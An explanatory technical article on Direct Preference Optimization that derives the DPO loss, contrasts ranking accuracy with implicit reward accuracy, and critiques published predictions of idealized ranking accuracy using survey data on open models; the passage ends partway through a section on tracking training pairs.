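# Low preference ranking accuracy of DPO-trained models and their implicit reward

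## What DPO trains and two ways to test its rankings

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs only a fixed set of comparisons and a classification loss, and many developers have adopted it for this simplicity.

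Researchers later tested open models trained with DPO and found that these models often give a higher probability to the response people rejected than to the one people chose. Other findings show that the scores a DPO-trained model implicitly assigns often rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than a separately trained scoring model does, though not under every change of data. The two groups of findings use different measures of accuracy, and a model can rank a pair correctly on one measure and incorrectly on the other because of how the DPO loss uses the starting model.

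### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

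Here $\pi$ is the model and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The product is tiny for any response of ordinary length, so researchers work with its logarithm. For example, a log-probability of −100 corresponds to a probability of about $4\times10^{-44}$. A log-probability closer to zero means a more probable response.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's manual for its language model training library, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Real pairs are longer. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used holds 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant, each ending in two responses and a label for the one a human preferred. When several raters judge a pair, the majority decides which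 response counts as chosen. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that most datasets rely on a single rater or publish only the final verdict, so the data seldom show whether a preference was overwhelming or close.

To learn from such pairs, both RLHF and DPO usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to estimate the strength of sports teams from match results. It supposes that every response has a scalar reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

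$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, an advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

### RLHF in outline

Training on preferences normally comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers further train a model, already pre-trained on a large body of text, on examples of good responses. Preference training starts from this fine-tuned model, and a frozen copy serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable fine-tuned model, they made one by training on the chosen responses alone.

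RLHF next fits an explicit reward model, a language model with an added linear output layer that gives each response a single score. Training minimizes the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which is the loss of a classifier that predicts the rater's choice under the Bradley–Terry model.

The language model then trains to produce responses with high scores, subject to a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

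$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the model in training. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers usually optimize this objective with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that requires repeated sampling from the language model during training. Rafailov and colleagues set out to remove both this sampling and the separate reward model.

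### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation begins with the best possible solution to the RLHF objective. Writing out the KL term puts everything under one expectation, and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The resulting products do not sum to one over all responses, so they do not form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, repairs this and defines a new model:

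$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_r$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is $\pi=\pi_r$, the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. At $\beta=0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 2.7, whatever the odds were under the reference model. At $\beta=0.5$, the same advantage multiplies them by about 1.2.

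This formula is of little direct use for training, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The intractable part now stands alone in a term that depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes their difference. What remains is a preference probability in terms of the optimal model and the reference model. Replacing the unknown optimal model with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximizing the likelihood of the raters' choices yields the DPO loss:

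$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big],\qquad \Delta_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes training has made to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and the average is over all pairs. The DPO loss is thus the reward-model loss with the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, in place of the score. The implicit reward is positive if training has made a response more probable than under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's.

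Dropping the prompt-only term loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preferences and the same optimal model. They also prove that each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one function of the log-ratio form, provided the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. DPO can therefore express any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows, at least if the language model can represent any distribution.

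At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model. Every margin is therefore zero, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. Each gradient step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight that starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues tried raising one likelihood and lowering the other without such a weight on a summarization task, the model filled its summaries with long runs of the word "when". Even with the weight, the loss can fall while both responses become less probable, because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

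### Two measures that can disagree

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, that is, $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)>\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The reference model plays no part in the comparison. Implicit reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Rearranging that condition gives

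$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}>\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly whenever training has raised the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, even if the rejected one is still more likely.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −100, and after training with $\beta=0.1$ these become −118 and −106.

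| | Chosen response | Rejected response | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −120 | −100 | −20 |
| Log-probability under the trained model | −118 | −106 | −12 |
| Change | +2 | −6 | +8 |
| Implicit reward | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.8 |

The margin is +0.8, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly and gives a 69% probability that a rater would prefer the chosen response. The loss on this pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.371. But the rejected response is still about 160,000 times ($e^{12}$) as probable as the chosen one under the trained model, down from about 485 million times before training. The pair therefore counts as correct for implicit reward accuracy but incorrect for ranking accuracy. Its weight in the gradient has also dropped from 0.50 to 0.31, so the push to raise the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's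 weakens well before their order reverses.

A small rearrangement by Chen and colleagues shows where the disagreement comes from. They split the quantity inside the loss into the trained model's log-ratio and the reference model's:

$$\text{margin}=\beta\,(m+c)$$

Here $m$ is the trained model's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $c$ is the reference model's log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one.

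The reference log-ratio $c$ is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. The margin is then positive whenever the trained model prefers the rejected response less strongly than the reference model does, even if it still ranks the pair wrongly. In the example, $c$ is 20 and the margin is 0.1 × (−12 + 20) = 0.8. The loss can therefore be low for a model that still prefers the rejected response, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes as a negative target margin.

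The implicit reward can also rank a pair wrongly when the model ranks it correctly. If the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −120, and training moves these to −108 and −112, the margin is −1.6. The implicit reward now favors the rejected response, although the model still gives the chosen one a higher probability. The two measures are guaranteed to agree on a pair only when $c$ is zero. When the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, a correct implicit reward guarantees that the trained model does too, but if the implicit reward is incorrect, the trained model may rank the pair either way.

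Before training, ranking accuracy equals the reference model's. Every pair is tied on implicit reward at that point, so implicit reward accuracy starts at 50% under the common convention of half credit for ties. A rise in implicit reward accuracy during training therefore reflects learning from the preference data, whereas a low ranking accuracy may mostly reflect the reference model.

### The effect of length

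Every additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than one, so long responses tend to have low probabilities regardless of their quality. Raters usually choose the longer response, which lowers ranking accuracy. A common correction is the length-normalized likelihood, $\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, whose logarithm is the average log-probability per token. In the example above, if the chosen response had 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, the trained model's averages would be −0.59 and −1.06, so the length-normalized ranking would be correct, as it would have been before training.

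Researchers disagree about whether the correction makes the measure more meaningful. Chen and colleagues report both versions but doubt the practical significance of the normalized one, because there is no clear way to sample text from length-normalized likelihoods. These likelihoods no longer sum to one over all responses, so *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes them from true probabilities, which require dividing by a further sum. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, instead treat the average log-probability as a close approximation to the quantity that guides generation. They note that it is standard for comparing candidates in beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable. Ordinary sampling favors Chen and colleagues' view because it draws each token without length normalization, while a procedure that compares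 finished candidates by their average log-probability is closer to Meng and colleagues' description.

The implicit reward needs this correction less because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's. Both models assign a low probability to a long response, so the subtraction removes most of the length penalty.

### Which measure is the right one

Chen and colleagues prefer ranking accuracy because people sample from a DPO model $\pi_\theta$, not from the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the model still gives the rejected response far more probability, an improvement relative to the reference model may not help a user much. They add that many preference-learning algorithms were designed with the aim of ranking preferred outputs above others. Meng and colleagues similarly object that DPO's reward involves a reference model that is absent at generation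 time. In their runs, only about half of the training pairs were ranked correctly by average log-probability.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the loss instead, treating DPO as a binary classifier that predicts which of two responses a rater will prefer. The predicted probability exceeds one half exactly when the margin is positive, so the sign of the margin is the classifier's decision. The paper defines contextual preference accuracy as the accuracy of these decisions, which is implicit reward accuracy over the whole population of prompts and response pairs, with half credit for ties.

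Standard results on logistic loss then connect the training objective to the measure. If $P$ is a predictor's contextual preference accuracy, $L$ its expected loss, and $P^*$ and $L^*$ the best values any predictor could reach, then

$$P^*-P\le\sqrt{2\,(L-L^*)}$$

A predictor whose loss is within 0.02 of the best possible loss is thus within 20 percentage points of the best possible accuracy, and the shortfall in accuracy goes to zero as the excess loss does. (Preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model can keep DPO from reaching $L^*$.) The inequality does not similarly bound the shortfall in ranking accuracy, because the order of raw probabilities also depends on $c$, which the raters' judgments do not determine.

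In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues wrote that the update increases the relative log-probability of preferred responses over dispreferred ones. Chen and colleagues cite this as evidence that DPO aims at high ranking accuracy. But an increase is literally a change from a starting point, and implicit reward accuracy measures that change, so the description fits either measure.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wills and colleagues present their measure as a test of how good a model's text is. Chen and colleagues describe ranking accuracy as a way to study how the algorithms work, and observe that a model that classifies preference pairs well might still write poor text. Wills and colleagues stress that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction, and the lost probability must then go to responses outside the pair. Even ranking accuracy bears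 only indirectly on generation. In the worked example, the more probable response has a probability of roughly $10^{-46}$, so a user would never see either one. Ranking accuracy directly measures whether a trained model still favors what raters rejected. Implicit reward accuracy is the better guide to what the model learned from the comparisons and how well it would work as a scorer.

The literature uses inconsistent names for implicit reward accuracy and ranking accuracy. "Rewards/accuracies" in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* and "accuracy" in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* both refer to implicit reward accuracy, so a rise in either doesn't directly show a change in ranking accuracy. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses "reward accuracy" for a comparison of summed log-probabilities, which is ranking accuracy.

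### Implicit and explicit reward models

Implicit reward accuracy also allows a comparison between DPO and the reward models of RLHF. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set the two kinds of model side by side. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. They differ in how they compute the reward. An explicit reward model reads the prompt and the response, forms a hidden representation (a list of numbers that summarizes the text), and multiplies it by a learned vector $\mathbf{u}$:

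$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle\mathbf{u},\mathbf{h}_{x,y}\rangle,\qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The implicit reward adds up log-probabilities over every token of the response, so it depends directly on the response's exact wording. Scoring a response also requires the reference model, as *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, specifies for its DPO entry. The model behind an implicit reward can write responses as well as score them, whereas an explicit reward model can only score them. Ranking accuracy does not apply to explicit reward models because they don't assign probabilities to responses, so comparisons between the two kinds use the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward.

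Razin and colleagues call it puzzling that such nearly identical models differ in accuracy on new data. The equivalence proof of Rafailov and colleagues does not explain this difference, because it shows which rewards a log-ratio can represent but not which of them a model will learn from a finite set of pairs.

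## Ranking accuracy of open models compared with the predicted accuracy

In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of openly available models and found that preference-trained models scored below 60% on most datasets. The paper also derives the accuracy that a perfect optimizer of the DPO or RLHF objective would reach, and reports that it is far higher. The low measured accuracy is well supported, but the predicted accuracy rests on assumptions that the tested models did not meet, and some of the published predictions are hard to reconcile with the formula behind them.

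### The survey

The survey's tables list fourteen models, although the accompanying text gives the number as sixteen. Seven were only pre-trained: GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Gemma 7B. Vicuna, Tulu 2 and Zephyr SFT also had supervised fine-tuning. The last four had preference training as well, with RLHF for Llama 2 Chat and Gemma IT and DPO for Tulu 2 DPO and Zephyr DPO. Most of the models have about 7 billion parameters, but GPT-2, which dates from 2019, is much smaller.

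Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 examples from each of six datasets, using the test split where one was available. They scored the models on both raw probabilities and length-normalized likelihoods. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the fourteen models.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Raw | Length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | Crowdworkers comparing two assistant replies | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% |
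| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | Reddit votes | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% |
| AlpacaFarm (validation, ties excluded) | Several human raters per pair | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | Synthetic pairs | 65.9–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% |
| StackExchange Preferences | Upvotes and accepted answers | 12.7–22.6% | 28.3–33.2% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 1.2–1.8% | 2.1–3.5% |

The UltraFeedback scores look very low mainly because of a different scoring rule. Each prompt has four responses, and a model gets credit only if it puts all four in the same order as the annotator. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so random guessing would succeed about 4% of the time. All the models score below that, but a score of 2% on UltraFeedback is not comparable with 46% on HH-RLHF. StackExchange uses the same exact-match rule.

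The synthetic pairs are an exception in the other direction, with eleven of the fourteen models ranking more than 90% of them correctly after length normalization and GPT-2 reaching 81.5%. Pre-trained models do this without having seen any preference labels, so the chosen and rejected responses must differ in a way that ordinary language modeling captures. Gemma IT is the outlier at 56.6%, although the pre-trained Gemma scores 93.1% and the two have almost the same raw accuracy.

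Raw ranking accuracy on the human datasets hardly depends on the model. On HH-RLHF, all fourteen models, from GPT-2 to models trained with RLHF, score within 1.2 points of each other. On Stanford Human Preferences, every model scores between 35% and 36% on the training split but only 23% to 25% on the test split. Memorized training data can't explain this difference, because GPT-2 shows it too and is older than the dataset. Since the scores change with the sample but hardly with the model, they mostly reflect properties of the responses. Length is the obvious candidate because it affects raw probabilities. Length normalization raises the scores on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

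### Tulu 2 and Zephyr before and after DPO

The survey includes Tulu 2 and Zephyr before and after DPO. This comparison is better evidence about the algorithm than the absolute scores are, because response lengths are the same in both measurements.

| Dataset | Tulu 2, raw | Tulu 2, normalized | Zephyr, raw | Zephyr, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test) | 46.7 → 46.1% | 51.8 → 51.4% | 46.2 → 46.5% | 49.5 → 50.9% |
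| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | 23.4 → 23.4% | 44.4 → 45.3% | 23.5 → 23.4% | 43.9 → 42.5% |
| AlpacaFarm | 41.9 → 42.1% | 53.2 → 53.4% | 41.5 → 42.1% | 54.5 → 54.3% |
| Synthetic GPT-J pairs | 77.8 → 77.7% | 94.3 → 94.4% | 78.9 → 79.6% | 94.3 → 95.1% |
| StackExchange | 22.4 → 22.1% | 32.8 → 32.5% | 22.3 → 22.3% | 32.2 → 33.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 1.3 → 1.6% | 2.9 → 2.7% | 1.5 → 1.8% | 2.7 → 3.5% |

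No raw score changes by more than 0.7 points, and no normalized score by more than 1.4. With 1,000 pairs, a single score near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the changes in the table are consistent with a small gain or none. A large gain on these datasets is very unlikely.

Zephyr's normalized score on UltraFeedback, the dataset used for its preference training, rises from 2.7% to 3.5%, a large relative gain that still leaves the model below chance. The Zephyr recipe, which *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) follows in its own experiments, is supervised fine-tuning on chat dialogues, then preference training on a version of UltraFeedback reduced to pairs. Exact match is a harsher test than this training because it requires the correct order of four responses, while the training compared only two at a time.

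The reference models that DPO starts from thus rank about half of the human preference pairs wrongly, or more when responses are ranked by raw probability. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses did not significantly raise ranking accuracy. They do not find this surprising, because such training gives the model no information about how the chosen and rejected responses compare.

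### The accuracy of a perfect optimizer

Even a model that optimized the DPO objective perfectly might rank some pairs incorrectly, because the objective also keeps the model close to its reference model. Low ranking accuracy therefore does not by itself show that training went wrong. Chen and colleagues derived the optimum for a single pair to find out how many pairs such a model would rank incorrectly.

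Let $\alpha$ be the true share of raters who prefer the chosen response. The remaining raters prefer the other one, so the expected DPO loss on this pair counts both verdicts in proportion:

$$-\alpha\log p-(1-\alpha)\log(1-p),\qquad p=\sigma\big(\beta(m+c)\big)$$

As before, $m$ is the trained model's log-ratio and $c$ the reference log-ratio. The derivative with respect to $p$ is zero when $p=\alpha$, so the best possible model predicts exactly the share of raters who agree. The margin that produces this prediction is the log-odds of $\alpha$:

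$$\beta(m^*+c)=\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}-c$$

Taking exponentials on both sides gives the formula in the paper:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The optimal RLHF solution gives the same formula, because the reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model is the log-odds of $\alpha$. The formula assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the language model is flexible enough to reach the optimum.

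The perfect optimizer ranks the pair correctly when the right-hand side is greater than one, which is the same as

$$\alpha>\sigma(\beta c)$$

Idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in a dataset that meet this condition. If the reference model ranks a pair correctly, $c$ is negative and any majority is enough. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the majority must be larger, by an amount that grows with both $c$ and $\beta$.

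In the earlier example, $c$ was 20 and $\beta$ was 0.1, so the threshold is $\sigma(2)$, or about 88%. If 75% of raters prefer the chosen response, their odds of 3 to 1, raised to the tenth power, multiply the reference model's odds by about 59,000. But the reference model favors the rejected response by a factor of 485 million, so the perfect optimizer still gives the rejected response about 8,200 times the probability of the chosen one. If 90% of raters prefer the chosen response, the multiplier is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, and the chosen response ends up about 7 times as probable as the rejected one. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 lowers the threshold to 73%, so a 75% majority would be enough.

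The optimizer's implicit reward is right in each of these cases, so even a model that has learned the raters' preferences exactly can have a ranking accuracy below 100%.

The formula needs the true proportion $\alpha$ of raters who prefer the chosen response, not a single rater's label. If every rater in the population preferred that response, $\alpha$ would be 1 and the optimal odds would be infinite. Chen and colleagues warn against treating one rater's vote as if it showed such unanimity. A model that treated every vote this way and minimized the loss without limit would rank all its training pairs correctly for any $\beta$, provided the labels did not contradict each other. The idealized accuracy only assumes that the model has perfectly learned the real distribution of opinion.

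### The measured gap on AlpacaFarm

Because the formula needs individual votes, Chen and colleagues made the comparison on the AlpacaFarm validation set, where four people rated each pair. Excluding ties, each vote is either 3–1 or 4–0. For unanimous votes, they assigned the rejected response a share of 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero. They computed the prediction at five values of $\beta$ (0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10) and reported the minimum, median and maximum. The alignment gap in the table is the median prediction minus the measured accuracy, in percentage points.

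| Model | Raw: measured | Raw: idealized (min / median / max) | Gap | Normalized: measured | Normalized: idealized (min / median / max) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 57 | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% | 44 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 57 | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 44 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 53 | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% | 19 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 59 | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 44 |

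The paper's headline range of 19 to 59 points comes from this comparison, and both ends belong to models trained with RLHF. The two DPO models have nearly identical gaps, at 57 points on raw probabilities and 44 after normalization. Chen and colleagues concluded that the models are far from the optimum of their training objective, then looked for the reason in the reference log-ratio.

### Problems with the prediction

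The formula describes a model that has learned from the same pairs it is tested on, using the true proportion of raters who preferred each response. Nothing suggests that the four models had seen the AlpacaFarm pairs. Many of the surveyed models have undocumented training data, and Zephyr's recipe uses labels from GPT-4, which may not share the preferences of AlpacaFarm's human raters. Even if Zephyr had perfectly optimized its objective on its own training data, it could still have ranked many AlpacaFarm pairs wrongly. The alignment gap therefore combines the effects of imperfect optimization, imperfect generalization, and disagreement between two groups of judges. Chen and colleagues write that their theory describes behavior on the training dataset and does not readily extend to other data. For these models, the idealized accuracy is better treated as an upper limit than as a prediction.

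Four votes are also a rough estimate of a proportion. If 75% of all people prefer a response, a panel of four will be unanimous in its favor almost a third of the time. The formula then uses odds of about 1,000 to 1 where the true odds are 3 to 1. The constant of 0.001 is a convenience, not an estimate, and it matters because the logarithm of these odds determines how large a reference error the vote can outweigh. The largest such error is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$:

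| β | Largest $c$ that a 3–1 vote outweighs | Largest $c$ that a 4–0 vote outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 | 691 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 69 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The prediction changes a great deal over this range of $\beta$, which spans a factor of 1,000. For models whose developers published $\beta$, a single prediction at that value would have been more informative than a range of predictions. The perfect optimizer's predicted accuracy never falls as $\beta$ decreases, so the median of the five predictions is the one at $\beta=1$ and the minimum is the one at $\beta=10$.

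These two figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. At $\beta=10$, even a unanimous vote can correct a reference error only up to 0.69, roughly the amount one token subtracts from the log-probability in the running example. A perfect optimizer should therefore barely differ from its reference model. Zephyr's reference model has a raw ranking accuracy of 41.5% on AlpacaFarm, yet the reported minimum is 90%. Reaching 90% would require about five in six of the misranked pairs to have a total log-probability difference below 0.69, which is implausible for responses that differ in length by more than a token or two.

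Reference errors elsewhere in the paper are much larger. In one HH-RLHF dialogue about choosing a VPN provider, the chosen reply is a long paragraph of advice, the rejected one is "You're welcome," and the reference log-ratio is 457.6. At $\beta=0.1$ even a 4–0 vote would not reverse it under the paper's adjustment, and at $\beta=0.01$ about 99% of raters would have to agree. AlpacaFarm pairs may be less extreme, but a median of 99% at $\beta=1$ would require almost all the reference errors to be below 6.9. The published raw predictions probably come from a calculation that differs from the one described.

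Chen and colleagues obtain the length-normalized predictions by putting length-normalized likelihoods into the same formula, but the derivation does not hold for these likelihoods. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens and $c$ is 20, so their average log-probabilities differ by 0.2. At $\beta=1$, a 3–1 vote adds 1.1 to the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The formula compares 1.1 with 0.2 and predicts a correct ranking. But the perfect optimizer has only reduced the total difference from 20 to 18.9, so it still prefers the rejected response. Normalization cannot change the order of responses of equal length, so the normalized prediction is wrong. It gives the vote about 100 times the weight it should have. When the lengths differ, the normalizing sum $Z(x)$ also no longer cancels.

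The measured and predicted accuracies should both use the same raw probabilities, so length alone does not create the gap between them. A long chosen response lowers the measured accuracy and, by raising $c$, should lower the predicted accuracy as well. Suppose a chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one and each extra token lowers its log-probability by 1. Then $c$ is about 50, and at $\beta=0.1$ a perfect optimizer reverses the order only if at least 99.3% of raters prefer the chosen response. A correct calculation would probably leave some gap for models trained with a small $\beta$, because a 4–0 vote at $\beta=0.1$ can outweigh errors of up to 69, but the published 44 and 57 points are not reliable estimates of its size.

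### Evidence from training pairs and later models

DPO-trained models also misrank many of their own training pairs, so their low ranking accuracy is not just a result of testing on unseen pairs. Meng and colleagues found that a model trained on UltraFeedback misranks almost half of the training pairs that its implicit reward ranks correctly. Chen and colleagues also trained their own models on HH-RLHF, and fewer than 10% of the training pairs misranked at the start had changed order by the point of lowest validation loss.

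Ranking accuracy can be much higher on some pairs. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO and report accuracies between 65% and 82% on held-out UltraFeedback data from the same distribution. The two highest, 79% and 82%, come from instruction-tuned versions trained on pairs of their own responses, with a separate reward model selecting the best and worst. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses independently of their quality, the same DPO models average only 53% to 56%. They rank about 90% of pairs correctly when the better response also has the better style, but only 13% to 19% when it has the worse style.

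Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by the trained model's own probabilities, as the 2024 survey does. However, both of their tests come from research on reward models, where DPO models are usually scored by their implicit reward, so the figures may not be directly comparable with the survey's. They also do not report the models' ranking accuracy before DPO, so it is unclear how much of the 65% to 82% accuracy the models already had.

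Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, does compare models before and after tuning. The paper measures length-normalized ranking accuracy for four sizes of Qwen2.5 on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, another benchmark for reward models. The instruction-tuned version scores higher at every size:

| Size of Qwen2.5 | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
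| 0.5B | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| 3B | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| 7B | 72.6% | 77.1% |

The differences for the two smallest sizes are within the statistical uncertainty, but the 4.4-point gain at 7B is larger than any change DPO produced in Tulu 2 or Zephyr. This gain does not contradict the earlier results, because the comparison covers the whole path from base model to instruction-tuned release and cannot isolate the effect of preference training. Accuracy also depends on the choice of pairs. Li found high accuracy on code and lower accuracy on safety, refusal and adversarial pairs, and the base models were already well above 50% overall. Size had a greater effect than tuning, with the 7B base model scoring 11 points higher than the 0.5B one.

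Training on more than two responses at a time may also help. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tests several methods that learn from ranked lists, on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of up to 8 billion parameters. All the methods recovered the target order better than the untrained baselines, with especially large gains for several of the smaller models. The main results are rank correlations, which cannot be converted into an alignment gap.

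No published study appears to have repeated the full comparison of measured and idealized accuracy on models released in 2025 or 2026. The two newer papers with pairwise scores use model families from 2024 or earlier. A replication would need several votes per pair, the reference model, and the $\beta$ used in training. It would also need to report the distribution of $c$ so that readers could check the predicted accuracy against the formula.

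## A training run in which the loss falls but few rankings change

Chen and colleagues trained their own models with DPO and tracked individual training pairs from start to finish to see how the rankings changed.

### Four groups of training pairs

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds for each model. Each run began with supervised fine-tuning and continued with DPO. GPT-2 and Pythia trained for five epochs (passes through the data), and Llama 2 for only one because of the cost. The researchers used half of the test set for validation. Most GPT-2 and Pythia runs began to overfit at the end of the first epoch, when their loss on these unseen pairs started to rise.

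The researchers then took a random 1,000 training pairs and sorted them into four groups, according to whether the reference model ranked the pair correctly and whether the model in training did. For two of the groups, the definition alone fixes the sign of the margin, $\beta(m+c)$:

| Reference model | Model in training | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Either sign | Either side of 0.693 |
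| Correct | Wrong | Always negative | Above 0.693 |
| Wrong | Correct | Always positive | Below 0.693 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either sign | Either side of 0.693 |

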